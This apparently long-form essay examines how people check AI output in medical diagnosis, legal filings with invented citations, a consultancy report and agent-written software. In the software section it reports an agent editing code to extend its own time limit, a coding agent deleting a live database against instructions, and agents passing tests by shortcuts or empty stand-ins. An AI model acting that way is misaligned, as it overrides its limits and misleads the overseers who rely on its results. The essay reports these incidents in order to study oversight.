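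A more direct test is to plant errors. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the model's advice on three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice, although everyone had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course wasn't enough to prevent this, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because there was no untrained group.

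Explanations might help a doctor spot such errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning leading to a single diagnosis. Radiologists who received the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and the other two versions produced no clear gain.

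Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors, but their figures only weakly support this. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4 per cent of the time and the version with little explanation 30.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was also right more often with step-by-step reasoning (80 per cent of cases) than without it (75 per cent), so radiologists who saw that version had better advice. In the cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step version had no significant advantage, although this comparison leaves out cases where the format may have mattered most. Radiologists were most often misled by the list of five diagnoses. They followed a wrong first entry at least 63 per cent of the time, perhaps because a list looks as if someone has already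 considered the alternatives.

Doctors catch some of the errors that medical models make. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, an experimental medical model from Google, as an assistant. The cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5 per cent of AMIE's responses. Many examples were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex or mentioning a feature that was not in the heart scan report. Assessments made with AMIE had fewer errors overall than those made without it. An invented scan finding is fairly easy to catch, because the cardiologist can check the report. The 6.5 per cent figure excludes any inventions the cardiologists missed.

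### What a doctor can check

Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking explains much of the difference between image reading and open-ended diagnosis. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can look at the spot. Software that marks growths during a colonoscopy works the same way and has also raised detection in randomised trials. When a language model proposes a rare kidney disease, the doctor has to repeat most of the reasoning to find out whether it is right. This would explain why kidney specialists rejected so many correct suggestions, but no trial has tested it. It also doesn't account for the Dratsch experiment, where the radiologists had the whole mammogram in front of them, though the suggestion they saw was an overall verdict that didn't mark anything for them to inspect.

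It also matters whether the doctor knows something the machine doesn't. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments. Most trials of language models remove this advantage by giving the doctor and the model the same written case, with the relevant facts already selected. The doctor can't notice that the patient looks worse than her test results or ask a relative what happened, so it's not surprising that the model does better alone. Doctors might do better in trials on real patients, or those trials might show that the information doctors add is often wrong or irrelevant. Few such trials exist. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, which found only 19 randomised trials among those using real-world data.

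MASAI used AI mainly for triage, to decide how many radiologists would read a scan, which leaves them freer to form their own opinions than a suggested diagnosis does. The radiologists also saw risk scores and marks, and had a default instruction to recall the women at highest risk, so the trial can't show how much each of these features contributed to the result. In the studies that *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* combines, using AI for triage left cancer detection about the same and reduced recalls by 11 per cent. Showing marks during a single reading was associated with 31 per cent more cancers found, but the estimate came from only two studies and the true effect could be zero. The marks may therefore account for some of MASAI's extra detections, while triage reduced the radiologists' work.

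Another option is to replace one of two radiologists with AI. In the prospective study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The AI read the mammograms independently, so it mainly provided a second opinion rather than advice on what the radiologist should see.

Individual doctors cannot easily judge how often a machine is wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had evaluated it. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors could see that a particular alert was false, but they had no easy way to count the cases the model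 had missed.

Checking single cases helps even less when the machine has been given the wrong goal. American health organisations chose patients for extra care with another commercial program, which ranked them by past medical spending as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program chose too few Black patients. Each score was still a reasonable forecast of spending. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing the scores of nearly 50,000 patients with their illnesses. In their simulation, ranking patients by illness instead raised the Black share of those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

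## Checking machine-written work in law and consulting

A machine's legal argument is in one respect easier to check than its diagnosis. The argument rests on earlier decisions that anyone with a database can look up in minutes, while a doctor often has to repeat most of the reasoning to test a diagnosis. Lawyers have still submitted hundreds of court filings that cite decisions an AI system invented.

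### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court, including people who represent themselves, certifies after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" that existing law supports the legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing it. An honest mistake about the law doesn't break the rule, but signing without a reasonable inquiry can, and so can defending an argument after learning that it has no basis.

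A lawyer who signs a filing has to make sure it is accurate, no matter who or what drafted it, so signing is supposed to include checking. Partners have always signed work by junior lawyers and students, and in *Mata v. Avianca* Judge Castel saw nothing inherently improper in getting help from a reliable AI tool.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts and wasn't admitted to this federal court, so he did the research and writing and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filings.

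The firm's research service, Fastcase, gave Schwartz only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. His first prompt told it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and he never asked whether this was correct. ChatGPT produced the argument without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up.

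| Date in 2023 | Check available | What the lawyers did |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March | Looking up each citation on a free website, which Schwartz knew was possible | He confirmed two cases on Fastcase. He quoted the invented ones from ChatGPT's excerpts, without the full text of any. |
| 1 March | Reading the cited cases before signing | LoDuca read the document for style and grammar, opened none of the cases and signed. |
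| 15 March | Avianca's reply, which listed seven decisions its lawyers couldn't find | LoDuca forwarded it unread. Schwartz read it and supposed the cases were unpublished or hard to get. |
| 11–12 April | A court order to produce nine decisions | LoDuca handed the task to Schwartz and gained extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. |
| 25 April | Reading the decisions before sending them to the judge | LoDuca signed a statement he had never seen in draft, with excerpts of eight decisions attached. One of them, "Varghese", was incoherent and had no ending. Schwartz had looked for it elsewhere without success and didn't tell the court. |
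| After 4 May | The court's warning that it might impose sanctions | By his later account, Schwartz now asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, and it answered that it was. He admitted using ChatGPT on 25 May. |

On 22 June, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty between them. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel found that both men had acted in bad faith, because LoDuca had made no inquiry and Schwartz had avoided confirming what he had strong reason to suspect. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply.

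Two lawyers were formally responsible for the filing, much as two radiologists are for a mammogram. But LoDuca was relying on a colleague of more than 25 years, and his review couldn't have caught an invented case. Avianca's lawyers, who knew the subject and wanted to find faults, caught the problem. Two pilots who share a plan tend to miss the same things, and opposing lawyers are less prone to this. However, the opponent has to pay for a check that the signer skipped. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, a New York appeal ruling in which the court made the same complaint about unchecked AI output. The check is also weaker when the opponent has no lawyer or can't afford a legal database.

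### The count of AI-invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions about material invented by AI, usually fake citations, in April 2025. His *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It also includes some decisions in which a court discussed alleged AI use without confirming it, which Charlotin calls a judgement call. He finds the decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). By 23 November 2026 he had 2,334 cases.

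Vaquill, which sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October, when it held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 cases from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. A separate database in Canada held 284 decisions in early November, and 83 per cent of the decisions reviewed concerned people without a lawyer, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

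Charlotin's worldwide quarterly count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He mainly credits better AI models and thinks the total is small, all things considered. Some of the decline may disappear as late entries are added. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but Robert gives only 117 for the fourth quarter, which suggests that many of the additions were older decisions. The Canadian count has not declined. It reached 146 decisions by late September, compared with 104 in all of 2025.

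None of these counts is an error rate, which would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings there were and how many contained invented material, including any that nobody noticed. If the number of AI-assisted filings doubled while the share with fake citations fell by a third, the count would still rise by a third. Counts also depend on which cases are included and where people look for them. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

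### Ayinde and the sanctions of 2026

English judges set out their position on 6 June 2025 in a ruling known as *Ayinde*, which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister representing a homeless man in a housing claim against a London council had cited five decisions that didn't exist. She denied using AI, but the High Court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included fake citations. In the other, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 decisions cited didn't exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI.

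The judges held that a lawyer must check research against authoritative sources, whether it comes from AI, a trainee, a client or anyone else. They referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to proceedings for contempt of court. The barrister's conduct was serious enough for such proceedings, but the judges decided against them, partly because she was so junior. They also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps, since published guidance had not been enough.

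In November 2026, the High Court criticised a senior Crown prosecutor's explanation for citing an invented case. According to the Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a guest post on an Irish political blog, the citation apparently came from an AI answer displayed during an internet search. This suggests that lawyers can rely on AI without opening a chatbot.

The largest sum Vaquill found in a US case involving a lawyer was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case with orders in December 2025 and March 2026. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases from their filing but left in the statements of law that depended on them, which the court called a cover-up. A suspension may hurt a lawyer more than a fine. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court suspended the lawyers from practising before it for six months, fined them $2,500 each and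 imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the filing.

In June 2026, Masnick reported in *ai hallucinations* that a campaign group's lawyers had been caught citing fake cases and had then filed a corrected brief with more fake cases in it.

Most penalties are far smaller. The median sum in Vaquill's American data is $3,000, and only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Even so, $3,000 could pay for checking twenty citations several times over. But a lawyer who expects never to be caught may not weigh the penalty against the cost of checking. Whether the client can recover any loss is a separate question of liability.

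### Tests of legal AI tools

Vaquill could identify the tool in only 117 of the American entries involving lawyers. About half of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Such products generally use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database and then gives the language model the documents it found. Suppliers had advertised this as a way to avoid or even eliminate invented citations.

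Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on between 17 and 33 per cent of questions, less often than GPT-4 on its own. LexisNexis's product answered 65 per cent of the questions accurately and Westlaw's research assistant 42 per cent, while a third product gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent.

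These figures are over two years old and are a poor guide to the products' accuracy today. The definition remains useful, because an answer can link to a real case and still be wrong. In one example, LexisNexis's tool explained abortion law using a standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who only confirmed that the cited case existed would have missed the error.

A newer test covered only invented citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fake. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

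Even the lowest rate is too high for a lawyer who doesn't check citations. If fake citations occurred independently, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one fake at a rate of 1.23 per cent, and a 74 per cent chance at 6.57 per cent. Fakes probably cluster in difficult subjects, so fewer briefs would be affected, but each would contain more of them.

GPT-5.1 has since been superseded too. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, supports Charlotin's view that better models explain part of the decline. When the models cited statutes from memory, the 13 proprietary ones invented almost no sections, while some small open models invented about a fifth of those they cited. Statutes are a smaller and more orderly body of text than court decisions, so the best models may do worse on case law.

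The remaining errors may also be harder to find. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases. Just over half were invented citations, 26 per cent misdescribed a real case and 20 per cent were false quotations. A database search exposes an invented case in a minute, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument.

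Tests of tools alone don't show how people perform with them. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 127 law students were given six realistic tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. They worked without AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves documents. Both tools improved quality overall. On the tasks with a clear effect, productivity, which combined quality and speed, rose by 38 to 115 per cent with Vincent and by 34 to 140 per cent with o1-preview.

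The students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also more invented material. The work of those using Vincent contained about as little invented material as the work of those without AI, which suggests that retrieval reduced the risk in practice. However, students in an experiment have no client and no opponent looking for faults. They may check less carefully than a lawyer whose name goes on a filing, or more carefully than an overworked lawyer.

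### Sampling in document review

Lawyers have also accepted machine judgements in document review for more than a decade without checking each one. In a lawsuit, each side usually has to give the other its relevant documents, which in a large company may be scattered among millions of emails. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from these labels to score the rest. Documents that score below a cut-off are discarded, and most of them go unread.

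Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the software found. Low recall deprives the other side of evidence. Precision is the share of the documents the software selected that are relevant, and low precision wastes the reviewers' time.

Suppose a company has a million documents. The software selects 100,000, and lawyers who read them all find that 80,000 are relevant, so precision is 80 per cent. To estimate recall, they need to know how many of the 900,000 discarded documents are relevant. They read a random sample of 1,500 of those and find that 15, or 1 per cent, are relevant.

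Missed documents ≈ 900,000 × 15/1,500 = 9,000

Recall ≈ 80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000) ≈ 90%

A different sample would have given a somewhat different result. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 5,000 to 15,000 missed documents, which means recall of between 84 and 94 per cent. Reading the sample takes 30 hours at 50 documents an hour, compared with 18,000 hours for the whole pile.

The method works less well when relevant documents are rare. If the software had found only 1,000 relevant documents and one in a thousand of the discarded ones was relevant, it would have missed about half of all the relevant ones. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents would contain only one or two relevant ones, too few for a reliable estimate. Sampling also treats all documents alike, although a single missed email may decide the case.

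Courts accepted these limits partly because reading everything by hand has similar ones. In a 1985 study, Blair and Maron had lawyers use keyword searches on about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers believed they had found at least three-quarters of the relevant documents, but they had found about a fifth. The study doesn't measure page-by-page reading. Grossman and Cormack (2011) compared manual review with technology-assisted review, using results from a public research competition. Technology-assisted review achieved average recall of 77 per cent and precision of 85 per cent, against 59 and 32 per cent for manual review. They chose the technology teams that had done best, and Cormack had worked on one of them, so an ordinary firm might see a smaller advantage.

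In 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, Judge Andrew Peck became the first American judge to approve the method, for use on about three million emails. The plan included a random sample of the documents the software had rejected. The law requires a reasonable search at a proportionate cost, and Peck stressed that the search need not be perfect. The English High Court approved a similar method in 2016. An opponent can challenge sampling results more easily than a party's promise that its staff read everything carefully.

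A lawyer still signs for the search, but here the lawyer is vouching for a reasonable process that may miss thousands of documents. The same approach would be a poor fit for the citations in a brief, because there are perhaps 20 of them, each takes minutes to look up, and one invented decision can mislead a judge. Garfield.Law, an AI-based English firm that opened in 2025, avoids the problem by not letting its system propose case law.

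Software may eventually take over much of the citation checking as well. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. It caught 84.4 per cent of the errors, but the accuracy score they report implies that only about 41 per cent of its warnings were correct. A few of the warnings they counted as false probably identified genuine mistakes by the original lawyers. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. An ordinary brief has fewer errors, so an even larger share of the warnings would be false. GPT-5 was reliable at spotting cases that didn't exist, which is the check Schwartz and LoDuca skipped, and weakest at spotting wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often leave them out.

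### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Consultants' reports have no opposing side to check them. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte review of the computer system that helps to impose penalties on jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The review had cost about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist, some attributed to people whose research he knew. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

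A corrected version appeared in October. Deloitte had removed more than a dozen references and the false quotation, and it disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system for part of the work. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It didn't publicly say that AI had caused the errors, though they closely resemble those in court filings.

Deloitte had approved the report and the department had accepted it, although a library search would have exposed the false references. Both may have concentrated on the findings, as LoDuca did on the grammar, and assumed that someone else had checked the sources. The department said that the substance and the recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, but anyone who tried to check the findings in the first version would have looked for evidence that didn't exist.

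Rudge caught the errors because he happened to know the field, and nothing guaranteed that someone with that knowledge would read the report. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes a KPMG report on AI that, like Deloitte's, was full of invented material.

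## Supervising AI agents in software engineering

People can check a program by running it, which they can't do with a consultant's report, and software teams have built their checking around this. A developer submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before it joins the shared code. Automated tests run the changed program on prepared examples and compare the results with the expected ones. If the tests pass and a reviewer approves, the team merges the change. If it causes trouble later, they can revert it, which restores the old code. AI agents now write many of these pull requests, often faster than people can read them.

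### How a coding agent works through a task

A coding agent combines a language model with software that lets the model open files, edit them and run commands. Suppose an online shop charges Norwegian customers the wrong postage, and a developer tells an agent to fix it. The model searches the shop's code for the part that calculates postage, reads it and drafts a plan. It then edits a file and runs the tests. If a test fails, it reads the error messages and changes the code again, repeating this until the tests pass or it reaches a limit on time or cost. The developer receives a pull request with a summary of the changes.

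A developer who asks an agent to change a shop's software may not say whether it is allowed to alter the list of countries, which the shop's tax calculations also use. The agent decides such points as it works. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes this as delegating discretion as well as action. Reconstructing those choices afterwards can take a lot of reading. In one study the report describes, five agents exchanged 90 messages while answering a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

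### Four kinds of oversight

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is an interview study of how 17 developers supervised coding agents. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts and interviewed them by video for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. The researchers sorted the developers' answers into four kinds of oversight.

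| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What they found difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, ruled out certain code libraries | Many kept the default settings and felt they had little control. |
| Joint planning | Revised a plan with the agent, split the task into small parts, wrote the crucial lines themselves | They couldn't tell in advance how much detail the agent needed. |
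| Real-time monitoring | Glanced at the agent's log, stopped it if it ran unusually long | A correction halfway through often failed, so they started again. |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes, ran tests, asked another model to check | Unfamiliar code took longer to read, and every fix meant another review. |

The interviewer asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so the categories partly reflect the questions. Much of the work in the first two rows is goal-setting. One developer gave the example of a program that plans a journey with a stop on the way. An agent with only a rough plan would build in that one stop, but the developer wanted users to choose how long to stop.

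Most participants never deliberately watched an agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because participants gave agents small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. That explanation may no longer apply to developers who leave agents running for hours.

Developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed the results. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable record of what it had done, and many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed summaries and lists of functions. Developers tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know, and one had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another ran two different agents on the same task and felt more confident if the agents agreed.

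Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than developers can review. Some are sensible, such as letting an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that will soon be thrown away, which risks little. Reading an agent's plan is a poor substitute for reading its code, because agents depart from their plans. Developers reviewing code in an unfamiliar programming language would catch few errors anyway, so it is better to ask a colleague who knows the language. One participant approved every line in serious projects, because colleagues made decisions that relied on the participant's understanding of the code.

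Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most had generous AI budgets. Interviews like these can reveal what experienced developers do, but not how common each habit is or how many errors get past it.

### When output outgrows review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, output rose to 2.09 times its earlier level.

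| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers only 1.5-fold. Together, the figures imply that people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, and that the number no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. About half of all pull requests had human approval without a comment, both before and after. Like a radiologist's signature, such an approval may be given after a careful reading or without any reading.

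AI probably caused only part of the doubling. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI had raised a typical adopter's output by 46 per cent by April 2026. Two other methods gave average gains since adoption of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The estimates differ because output and AI use both rose steeply across the company at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate AI's effect.

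Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, which suited the tools better than old code did.

Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among the contributors who automated most, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was only about 50 per cent in early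 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30 per cent. Part of that decline came from a change in which projects were active. Some fleet operators were evidently working without much review before they began using agents.

People can review less code without paying less attention to the code they do read. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. But according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments than those written by people.

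### What a stable revert rate shows

At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly as AI use spread. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. This is fairly good evidence against a sudden increase in code that visibly broke things.

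The revert rate is much weaker evidence about faults that stay hidden than about those people notice, because a team reverts a change only after somebody has noticed a problem and decided that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. A mistake that lets one customer see another's invoices might go unnoticed for a year, especially if fewer people read the code. Code that works but is badly organised may slow down every later change without anyone reverting it.

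He and colleagues estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level raised pull requests per developer 1.8-fold, reverts 1.4-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold. There were therefore more reverts, even though they made up a smaller share of pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones. Knowing that would be more useful for judging quality than the revert rate is.

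### From written code to released software

The company counted pull requests, but its customers benefit only from software that reaches them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. It measured coding activity in commits, the saved changes that make up a pull request. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain reached 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones.

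Most of this gain disappeared before release. According to MIT Sloan, developers using AI started 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. Four major app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the steps that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one can replace the other only to a small extent. Suppose that AI effort A and human effort H both start at 1 and count equally. In the formula economists commonly use for this, output is then

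(½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising A by 180 per cent while H stays the same increases output by 24 per cent, and unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are an assumption, but other weights also produce a ceiling, much as fixed human time limits the speed of a job under Amdahl's law.

The two studies are compatible. A pull request is closer to a finished product than a commit is, but it still comes before release, and He and colleagues didn't measure what customers received. Flat total usage doesn't prove that the new apps are useless, because people have limited time for apps and some may have switched from an old app to a better one.

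### The Bun port

Human review is less of a bottleneck when tests can do much of the checking. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. He hoped Rust would prevent many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The agents took 11 days, and the model use cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner isn't a neutral source, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

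Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over the 11 days, at most four at a time, with about 64 agents working at peak. He first spent three hours with the model on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent made each change and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to look for errors. Another agent then applied their corrections.

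For most of that time, Sumner read the agents' output and looked for problems. Early on, agents working in the same files undid one another's work. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run, some agents replaced failing parts with empty stand-ins. He dealt with both problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. He also compared much of the new code with the old, but he couldn't have read all of the more than one million added lines.

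Before it was merged, the Rust version passed Bun's entire test suite on every platform. The suite included nearly 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running and reports that no one had skipped or deleted any.

These tests could replace much of the code reading because the new Bun was supposed to do what the old one did. The tests existed before the port, and because they were written in TypeScript, they could run unchanged on both versions. Someone who wants a new feature usually has no existing version to match and no tests written beforehand. If an agent misunderstands the feature, it may write the wrong code and a test which that code passes. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues was willing to leave the code unread only if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests captured what the designer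 wanted.

Even Bun's tests missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and his team has fixed them all. In one, the agents had copied a necessary step into a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from release versions, so the step ran during debugging but not for users. In another, a placeholder value cut the maximum number of long file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects.

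The count of 19 covers only faults that someone has found, and the new version was still available only as a preview when Sumner published the count. However, Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer, which confirms that the Rust version was in use but not that it is free of serious faults.

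Tests can also pass for the wrong reason. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to calculate the speed of each fruit fly in a video, with a light on and off, and average the results. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group, and its answer passed because that fly's speeds happened to be close to the average. The scientists discovered the shortcut only by looking at how the agent had worked. A second video with different flies would probably have exposed it too, and that check would have been easier to repeat.

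### Are agents pushing people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make supervision harder and make people worse at it. An agent produces plans, logs and requests for permission faster than its user can take them in. After approving many requests, users stop paying close attention. If something goes wrong, they are as badly placed to take over as the operators Bainbridge described. Mitchell and colleagues warn that companies may then train later models on these users' feedback, which would reinforce the problem.

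Passi and Singh similarly argue that a pause button is useless to a user who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. To intervene effectively, a user needs to know the agent's limits, see what it is doing and have real control over it. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them to share the burden by providing readable records, training and time to review.

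These works are less independent than they look, because Passi co-wrote both of them and also the interview study that Mitchell and colleagues cite as evidence. Much of their other evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation. The records of He and colleagues support part of the argument, since human review covered a smaller share of the code and contained fewer comments. But people at that company were reviewing more pull requests than ever, so agents had spread their attention thinner without removing them from the review process.

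People may not need to follow every step an agent takes if software restricts what it can do and tests what it produces. Mitchell and colleagues object that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. They are right about the agent's behaviour, but a team can still test each program the agent writes, as Sumner did.

Permissions can reduce some of the remaining risk by making certain actions impossible, provided the agent can't change the permissions. When some experiments exceeded the time limit in Sakana AI's tests of its "AI Scientist", the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Written instructions are weaker than permissions. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to make no changes. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use for development from live ones. Sumner also found that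 instructing agents was not enough. Some of Bun's tests use huge amounts of memory or start thousands of processes, so he had the operating system impose limits, though the machine still crashed several times.

Automated reviewers catch faults in code. During the Bun port, one flagged a change that would free the same piece of memory twice, although the code compiled and looked plausible. But researchers have only begun to measure how many errors such reviewers miss, and a reviewer built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may make the same mistakes.

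For work like the Bun port, tests, permissions and monitoring software can replace most line-by-line reading. People still have to decide what the tests should require and what the agent may access or change, and a developer who has lost track of the code may decide badly. Mitchell and colleagues are right to worry about this, but that doesn't mean people should go back to approving each step.

### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

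A company can also require approval from someone more experienced. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes. Amazon disputed how much AI was to blame for the outages.

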